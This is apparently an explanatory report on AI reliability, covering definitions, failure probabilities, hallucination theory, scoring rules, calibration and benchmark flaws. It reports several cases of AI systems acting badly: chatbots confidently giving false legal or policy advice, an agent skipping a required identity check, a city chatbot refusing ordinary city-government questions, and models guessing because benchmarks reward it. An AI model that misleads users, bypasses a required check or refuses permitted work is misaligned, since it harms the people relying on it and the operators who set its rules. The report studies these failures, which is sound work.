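# Reliability risks in AI systems: wrong, inconsistent and fragile outputs

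## What reliability means for an AI system

In engineering, reliability is a system's ability to keep doing what its users need. Engineers have long measured it in aircraft, reactors and ordinary software. In AI systems, reliability failures include wrong answers, answers that change from one attempt to the next, and errors that appear when someone rephrases a request or a database changes its format. These failures occur in ordinary use, even without an attacker.

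An AI agent can get a rule wrong. Air Canada's chatbot answered that customers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had flown. The airline's policy ruled out refunds after travel, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) retell that case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and add some imagined ones. In one, an agent receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and denying it twice. In another, a travel agent program correctly books a flight for "Friday morning" but books the wrong one when a colleague writes "Friday AM". In a third, an agent does what the customer wanted but breaks a company rule by skipping the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference.

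The skipped check is harder to classify because the caller was the account holder and no harm followed. Whether the agent failed depends on what the airline required of it.

### How a language-model agent produces an answer

Such an agent usually runs on a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. Because of sampling, two runs of an identical request can diverge at a single word and end in opposite decisions.

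A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw score for each token, zᵢ, by the temperature T before converting scores into probabilities, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Suppose only two continuations are possible at the decisive point in the refund reply, and at a temperature of 1 "approved" has a probability of 60% and "declined" 40%. At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes roughly 69 to 31, and at 2 it becomes roughly 55 to 45. At zero the software always picks the more likely word, although in practice some variation remains.

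An agent is an AI system that takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task, such as looking up a booking, reading a policy page and issuing a refund. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called a scaffold, gives the model a list of available tools, finds tool requests in its output, runs those tools and feeds the results back. Rabanser and colleagues tested each set of tasks with only one scaffold, and they caution that another could produce a qualitatively different reliability profile. A reliability figure therefore describes the whole agent, not just the model.

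Researchers mostly test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) formally defines such a task as a description in ordinary language, an initial state of the environment, a set of tools, and a verifier. The verifier is a function that compares the final state with the initial one and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. It can miss a skipped step, such as when an agent refunds the right amount to the right customer without the required identity check and the database doesn't record whether the check took place.

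### The standard definition

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as how well an item can "perform as required" without failing, over a stated time interval and in stated conditions. It takes this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies.

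The words "as required" mean that reliability depends on what someone has decided the system should do. If an airline requires an identity check before every refund, an agent that often skips the check is unreliable. Skipping it would not make the same agent unreliable at an airline with no such rule.

The time interval can be measured in units other than clock time. A note to the definition in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) allows any unit that suits the item, such as operating cycles or distance run, as long as people state which one they are using. *Reliability*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, suggests calls to an algorithm, miles driven by an autonomous vehicle, or the length of a customer's conversation with a chatbot. For a refund agent, requests are probably a better unit than hours, because an idle agent has no chance to fail. The IEC's online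 vocabulary may be moving in the same direction, since the draft revision in Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) replaces "time interval" with "interval".

ISO/IEC lists the given conditions as mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. These items come from machinery, but an AI agent has comparable conditions, including the languages its customers write in, the tools it can reach, the load on the servers, and the version of the model and its instructions. A reliability figure measured on English-language refund requests does not apply to complaints in Polish about lost luggage, and it may not hold after a model update.

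### The reliability function and what it presupposes

Nobody can read an ability off a dial, so engineers convert it into a probability. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a system performs as required from time 0 to time t under the given conditions. Electropedia adds the usual assumption that the item is in working order at the start. If F(t) is the probability that the first failure comes at or before time t, then

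R(t) = 1 − F(t).

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that a device runs for time t without failing is R(t) = e^(−λt). A device that fails on average once every 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of running for any given 100 hours without failing.

For a system that handles separate requests, reliability can be measured over the number of requests N instead of over time. If each request fails with probability θ and failures are independent, the probability of handling N requests without a failure is R(N) = (1 − θ)^N. For example, an agent that fails on 2% of refund requests has about a 36% chance of handling 50 of them without a failure.

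These formulas are easy to compute, but the conditions for using them are harder to meet. Users need a definition of failure, and they need to know which requests arrive and how often, a distribution that reliability engineers call the operational profile. They also need to set bounds on the operating conditions, because the guarantee holds only within them.

A system's failure probability depends on its operational profile, which is how likely each possible demand is to arrive. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the failure probability of a simple system as a weighted sum. The probability of each possible demand x, P(x), is multiplied by 1 if the system's response to x is a failure and by 0 if it is not, and the results are added. Two people who use the same program can thus face different failure probabilities. Zhao cites test results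 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resembled the first set 90% of the time and the second set 10% of the time would see about 87% correct answers. With the proportions reversed, the same model would give about 59%.

A benchmark score alone does not establish how reliable a system will be in use, because the benchmark's builders choose its tasks, often picking hard ones to expose weaknesses. To estimate the failure rate in use from the score, an assessor has to show that the tasks resemble what a particular group of users will ask, or reweight the results to match those requests.

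### Faults, errors and failures

So far "failure" has covered everything that goes wrong, but engineers use more specific terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a causal chain from fault to error to failure, which the refund agent can illustrate.

Suppose the airline changes its refund policy and someone leaves the old page in the folder of documents that the agent searches. The old page is a fault, the cause of whatever goes wrong later. It stays dormant, doing no damage, until a customer asks about bereavement fares. The agent then retrieves the page, and the old rule enters the text from which the model composes its reply. The old rule in that text is an error, which in the technical sense means a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service departs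 from correct service. Here, it occurs when the customer receives a promise of money that the airline does not owe.

The chain can stop before a failure occurs. For example, a later step might check the draft reply against the fare database and correct it, so the fault and error cause no failure. The chain can also continue, because one component's failure is a fault for the next. If a second agent copies the false promise into the customer's file, that starts a new chain.

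In this example an employee can find the page and delete it. The fault is often harder to identify in an AI system. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues observe that AI systems commonly lack a clear specification, and that many of their faults are neither programming bugs nor hardware defects. Perhaps for that reason, most writers on AI use "error" loosely for any wrong output, as this report does from here on.

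The distinction between faults and failures still matters because the number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure on average once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A developer who fixes many odd chatbot answers may therefore do very little to improve reliability for the typical customer.

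### Why the classical definition fits agents badly

Rabanser and colleagues draw on safety-critical engineering but decline to apply its formula to language-model agents. They argue that all three of the formula's assumptions are currently ill-defined for such systems.

It can be unclear whether an AI agent has failed. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, as with the skipped identity check, or produce an outcome that looks fine but violates an unwritten constraint. A formula that requires each run to be marked as a success or a failure doesn't specify how to mark these runs.

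The operational profile of an AI agent is open-ended. The designers of a railway signalling system can list the demands it will face, but an agent with a web browser may meet any page, tool or instruction in ordinary language, most of which no designer listed. There is therefore no fixed distribution of demands to average over. The operating conditions are not clearly bounded either. The agent's behaviour is partly random, and the software, data and user habits around it change over time, so the conditions of the test may no longer exist a few months later.

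Despite this difficulty, they measure reliability by scoring agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of rule violations. They describe the result as a working way to measure reliability, not a new definition of it. They cite software engineering as a precedent, since people counted defects and estimated failure rates before mature formal models existed. After referees' comments, they considered changing the paper's title to make clear that it was about measurement, but they kept it because the work was already circulating under that title, and added the explanation to an appendix.

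Zhao disagrees, arguing that a language model is still software and that its reliability is still a matter of how likely the service is to meet its stated requirements in future use. The difficulties "call for more careful modelling, not a different meaning of reliability". Zhao gives the example of a support agent that answers billing questions but cannot change the customer's account. The operator accepts a version of it only if the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%, with 95% confidence. Assessors could show that a version meets this hypothetical threshold by finding no serious failures in 119 conversations, provided they sampled the conversations independently from real use and judged every one correctly.

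Conversations with an AI system may not be independent. They may share a customer, an outage or an outdated document, and then each adds less information than an independent one would. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability in the classical way, as the probability of failure-free operation over a number of future tasks under a given operational profile. Its method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. The paper acknowledges that agents whose outcomes depend on one another through memory or tool use violate this assumption and need a fundamentally different model.

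*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of a real system, an agent that reads a European Chemicals Agency page about a substance and returns the official hazard codes. Failure is easy to define here because the output either matches the agency's record exactly or does not. The researchers ran three models ten times on each of nine substances and assumed that 80% of future requests would concern substances with more than one hazard statement. GPT-5-mini did not fail in any of its 90 runs, yet its estimated probability of handling the next ten requests without a failure ranged from 69% to 99.5%, depending on the calculation's starting assumptions. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, which failed 7 times in 87 valid runs, the range was 26% to 42%. The researchers warn that these ranges are probably too narrow, because 90 runs on nine substances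 are not 90 independent requests.

Zhao's position looks right for narrow services. An operator with a written policy, a short list of tools and a log of past requests can state all three presuppositions and then argue about the numbers. For an agent with a browser and access to someone's email account, nobody has a credible list of demands, so the position of Rabanser and colleagues looks stronger. Some researchers try to adapt the formula itself: *Beyond pass@1* (2026) keeps the vocabulary of R(t) but replaces time with the duration of the task. An official method is still some time away. ISO/IEC's planned technical specification, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, had only reached the working-draft stage on 27 May 2026.

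### Risk

Even an accurate failure probability doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, so risk combines the probability of a failure with its severity. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the risk from constraint violations by multiplying the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of the violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

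A risk score that multiplies the probability of a violation by its severity can be misleading. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of its tasks has a risk of 0.02, and so does an agent that commits a grave one in 2%, but few airlines would consider the two interchangeable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave this score out of their overall reliability average, where good results on other measures could hide a rare disaster. Avižienis and colleagues describe an older engineering practice that avoids the problem by sorting failures into severity levels and generally setting a maximum acceptable probability for each level. An airline could then tolerate a misspelled name in one reply out of a hundred but set a much lower limit for refunds to the wrong person.

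## Wrong answers, and whether the system signals them

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. When journalists tested it, it told them, "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips". Taking the tips would have been illegal, but the reply cited the city's own payroll information in support (Boing Boing, 2024). The chatbot also said that landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance, although Quartz notes that such discrimination has been illegal in the city since 2008, with some exceptions.

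The city had built the chatbot for questions like these, and nobody had tricked it. Nothing in the replies gave a business owner reason to doubt them. The web page carried a note that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the first news reports, the city replaced this note with a more prominent warning against treating the responses as legal advice, according to THE CITY (2024). Both warnings applied to every answer, so users could not tell from them which answers were wrong.

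The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

### Four outcomes behind one score

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a stated set of tasks. A chatbot can answer a question correctly, give a wrong answer with high confidence, give a wrong answer with a warning, or decline to answer. An accuracy score counts the correct answers and does not distinguish between the other three outcomes.

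Suppose two chatbots each receive the same 100 questions about city rules.

| | Right | Wrong, confident | Wrong, with a warning | Declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Chatbot B | 80 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 80% |

A shopkeeper who follows every confident answer makes 20 mistakes with chatbot A and 3 with chatbot B. Using B also means making some phone calls, but these are usually less of a burden than a fine.

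New York's technology office said its chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had calculated this figure by dividing by the number of "recorded" prompts instead of the number of questions people asked. Dividing by the number of questions, which was larger, gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out responses it had itself categorized as "Room for Improvement".

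The chatbot often declined to answer questions it should have answered. The office reviewed 48 such questions and found that the chatbot had given no answer to 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. It responded to some questions about rubbish collection and business licences by saying that it only covered New York City government topics, although both are city government topics. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August 2025, 50 rated it badly. The office instead reported negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied.

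### Why training on text leaves false statements behind

Researchers call a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of where hallucinations come from. It begins with a test in which the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

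Kalai and colleagues' account follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust a model until it assigns high probability to the text in a very large collection. In post-training, they adjust it further so that it behaves like a useful assistant. The mathematics mostly concerns pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits the training text well will still generate false statements, even when every statement in that text is true.

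The proof compares writing true statements with an easier job, which is sorting statements into valid and false ones. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the true training text. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter: it accepts a statement if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

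err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of statements the sorter puts in the wrong pile, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ (explained below) measures one kind of mismatch between the model and the text. Roughly, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will produce false ones at least twice as often as it missorts statements.

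One example is the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, for which one date is right and 364 are wrong. Without any information, a well-fitted model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. It is right about the false half of the statements and wrong about the valid half, so err_sort is 1/2. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that names one of the 365 dates at random has an actual error rate of 364/365, also about 99.7%.

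The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this because it rewards resemblance to the text, and people who write about a birthday mostly state the date. A model that always declined would make no errors but would fit the text very badly. The quantity δ measures one kind of mismatch with the text. It is the gap between how often the model's own output falls among the statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often real text does. Scaling those probabilities up or down to reduce the gap would improve the fit, so ordinary training tends to close it.

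To estimate how many facts a model cannot learn from its training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the facts that appear exactly once in the data and divide by the size of the data. This fraction, the singleton rate, approximates the chance that the next fact drawn from the same source is missing from the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

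The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. With a singleton rate sr, N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the right-hand side is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, which makes the right-hand side negative and the theorem uninformative. For large collections, the bound is close to the best possible, since the paper also describes a way to train a model with δ = 0 whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

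The theorem explains why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which the training text repeats many times, but often invent one for a person mentioned only in an obituary. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern, and other errors have other causes. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. A language model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't process it letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues also list as causes of error false statements in the training text, prompts unlike anything in it, and problems too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

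### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline when it lacks the facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers compete on discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is the better choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and its scoring instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer with an invented detail.

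They propose to change the scoring rule, and to state it in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the probability of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The average score is therefore positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

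| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, chatbot A from the earlier example scores 80 − 60 = 20 points. Chatbot B, with 8 wrong answers, scores 80 − 24 = 56, even if its warnings score no points.

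The American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance examinations have done so too. Such penalties are also familiar in research on hallucination, but benchmark builders have mostly left them out of the instructions. Kalai and colleagues think that stating the confidence threshold for answering matters. If a test hides the penalty, no single model is best overall, because a high penalty favours models that abstain more often and a low one favours models that answer more often. If the test states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds it. They call this behavioural calibration. An assessor can check for it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

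They also want the rule in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, where models fix real software bugs. A separate hallucination test does little good if many better-known leaderboards reward guessing.

### Objections

One difficulty with the account is how it treats truth. It grew out of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the earlier framework a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, even if they are true, and repeating Wikipedia's errors doesn't count as hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids part of this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, and by assuming that the training text contains no errors, though real text contains many. Kalai and colleagues reply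 that errors in the text would raise the error rate, so their lower bound should still hold. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but their reply doesn't establish its size.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the theorem covers only pretrained models, which few people use directly. The singleton rate therefore does not estimate how often a finished chatbot errs. Kalai and colleagues also reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to output "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor model of human language.

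The theorem also fits some failures much better than others. New York's rule on tips is not an obscure fact of the kind that appears only once, in an obituary. The chatbot cited a requirement that employers report tips and concluded from it that employers could keep a share. This looks more like bad reasoning from a relevant document than a missing fact, and the singleton rate has no bearing on that kind of error.

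The argument about grading is harder to assess. It shows what a test-taker who wants the highest score should do, but not that developers' use of these benchmarks made their models guess. There may also be a more mechanical cause. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes research by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on one of its own models. Anthropic found a circuit that produces "I don't know" by default and a "known" signal that switches it off for familiar names. The signal can fire for a familiar name even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then makes something up. The two explanations are compatible, since training against different tests might well change how easily the signal fires.

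Someone also has to pick the threshold. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which differs between a pub quiz and a tax return. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical, and settle for stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary. They also concede that some errors are worse than others. Their definition counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just as it does an entirely invented one.

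### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The threshold rule is useful only if a system's confidence is related to its chance of being right. Developers can measure that confidence in several ways, such as reading the probabilities the model computes for its tokens or asking the model to give a percentage.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, as are about 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

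A system's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. If a system gives every answer a confidence score of 70% and is right 70% of the time, its scores are calibrated but identical for right and wrong answers. They lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

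The Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts, covers both properties in one number. Write pᵢ for the stated confidence in answer i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For n answers,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The next table compares three hypothetical systems that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. For both Y and Z, the answers fall into two groups of 50, one with 45 right and the other with 25. Y and Z differ only in the confidence they attach to each group.

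| System | Stated confidence | Brier score | Discrimination | Wrong answers found by checking the 50 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% on everything | 0.21 | 0.50 | 15 on average |
| Y | 90% on one group, 50% on the other | 0.17 | 0.74 | 25 |
| Z | 99% on one group, 90% on the other | 0.25 | 0.74 | 25 |

System X is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so checking half its answers finds half its 30 mistakes. System Y is also calibrated, and its confidence partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. System Z is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, but it ranks its answers exactly as well as Y does.

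The Brier score equals a base term that depends only on accuracy (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting answers into groups with different success rates. X has neither penalty nor credit. Y has a credit of 0.04. Z has the same credit and a penalty of about 0.08.

Z would also be much easier to repair than X. Someone with a record of Z's past answers could turn it into system Y by replacing "99%" with "90%" and "90%" with "50%". Relabelling wouldn't help with X, because X gives the same figure to every answer. New York's chatbot had the same defect. The warning that its responses could be inaccurate was true, but it applied equally to the advice about tips and to any correct answer about opening hours. To be safe, a business owner would have had to check every answer, which would have left little reason to use the chatbot.

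### What the newest models do

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers separately from declined ones. Its factual questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Declining carries no penalty, so this is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

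The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it fails to give a right answer, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the answers are false.

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. The first two columns of the next table come from Artificial Analysis, and the others are calculated from those rounded figures.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
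|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in its round, two points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.5 gave 37 wrong answers per hundred questions, while Gemini gave 22, a difference that a leaderboard that ranks models only by accuracy would not show.

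Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. Scores from different months are not strictly comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' results. The models probably did not improve by memorising the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

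Claude Fable 5.2 leads mainly because it gets more questions right. When it does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model on the list. Its net score is at most 64, because three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top places with scores of 67, 65 and 64. A net score of at most 64 and a hallucination rate of 4% limit its accuracy to about 65%, give or take a point for rounding. It gives a wrong answer to at most about 4 questions in a hundred, compared with 12 for Claude Fable 5.2, but it leaves many more unanswered.

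Which of the two is more useful depends on how harmful a mistake is. If Gemini 4 Carbon does reach 65% accuracy, with about 1.4% wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 would lead by 67 to about 64 when a wrong answer loses 1 point. If it loses 3 points, Gemini would lead by about 61 to 43. Kalai and colleagues recommend telling models about the penalty, which might change how they answer.

A low hallucination rate can be as misleading as high accuracy when reported alone, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In Artificial Analysis' results from when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was new, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

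Developers' own figures need similar caution. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that, on launch day, the page first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and a few hours later as 2%. The same edit lowered the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of available model performance. Astra's rate was well below Sol's in both versions, so the ranking of the two models was more stable than the rates themselves.

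Short factual questions are also a narrow test. People now often ask AI systems for long documents, in which a single invented detail can cause harm. The version of the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each document against the task's source material. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This rule is stricter than any in the threshold table, and arguably right for a document that a lawyer will sign.

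### Faulty answer keys

All these measures depend on the benchmark's own answers being right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked fifteen older benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using because models already scored so well on them. The common view was that the remaining errors came mostly from faults in the tests.

The researchers gave each question to several leading models of the time and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One question from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and then asks how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2.

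In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, 26 were removed as faulty and 1 was corrected. A model that answered every remaining question correctly but failed on the 26 faulty ones would have scored 91% on the original sample. No one could have told from the score whether the model had failed only on faulty questions or really got one problem in eleven wrong.

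| Benchmark | Subject | Average errors per model, before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | School arithmetic | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| HotpotQA | Reading comprehension | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The common view was therefore about half right. Benchmark faults caused most of the apparent errors on most of the tests, but the models also made real ones. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" was. Most of the models chose the pen rather than the coffee. On another question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there cannot be a fraction of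 a bus. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well avoid such mistakes, but better models do not fix the faults in the old tests.

The cleaning method misses questions where every model agreed with a wrong answer key, because nobody inspected them. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat their counts of bad questions as minimums.

Answer-key errors do more damage under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test correctly, but the answer key is wrong on 5 of them. Under ordinary grading, the model scores 95. At a threshold of 0.75, it also loses 3 points for each of those 5 questions and scores 80. A developer who adopts the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues therefore needs a more accurate answer key than before.

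Tests of whether a model will decline to answer also have faults. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, deliberately includes questions whose answers are not in the accompanying passage. Some of its writers made these by altering an answerable question, with results such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues discarded 66 of the 250 SQuAD2.0 questions they examined, and benchmark errors accounted for 91% of the mistakes that models seemed to make on it.

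Benchmark builders now repair their tests more often. Artificial Analysis lists a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which originally had 2,500 very hard academic questions. It also lists two revised versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks. One corrects the instructions and test environments, and a later one keeps the same 66 tasks and changes only the programs that score them.

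### Looking things up, and learning to decline

If a model gets rare facts wrong because its training text hardly mentions them, an obvious remedy is to let it look them up. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. Retrieval gives the model access to facts it could not have learned and gives the user a source to check.

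Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Retrieval also does not prevent errors like the miscounted letters, where the information was already in the prompt. The New York chatbot pointed users to city web pages and cited an official source for its advice on tips. The citation probably made the advice more dangerous, because a business owner has more reason to trust a claim with an official reference.

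Models can also be trained to decline to answer. Standard post-training methods, which reward a model for responses that people or other models prefer, have reduced some hallucinations, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that the training text repeats. Teaching a model the missing facts afterwards has had mixed results. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate, then raised it.

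Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% shows that a late-2026 model can decline most of the factual questions it would otherwise get wrong, but it also declines some it could have answered. A developer can reduce wrong answers simply by making a model more reluctant to answer anything, which reduces right answers too. To give up the wrong answers and keep the right ones, a model has to be better at telling which questions it would get wrong. New York's chatbot failed in both ways, since it turned away questions about rubbish collection and had confidently told employers that they could keep their workers' tips.

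## Different results from the same request

Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same request give the same result. A shop owner and an employee might ask a chatbot the same question about tips and get opposite answers. An accuracy score from a single test run cannot show whether the system would get the same questions right the next day.

People expect three things of a consistent system. It should decide the same refund request the same way each time. Its answers to related questions should not contradict each other, so it shouldn't tell a customer that all tickets bought in May are refundable and then refuse to refund one. It should also behave the same way over time, even if the provider changes the software. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it could repeat the same two contradictory rules every time.

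### What counts as the same result

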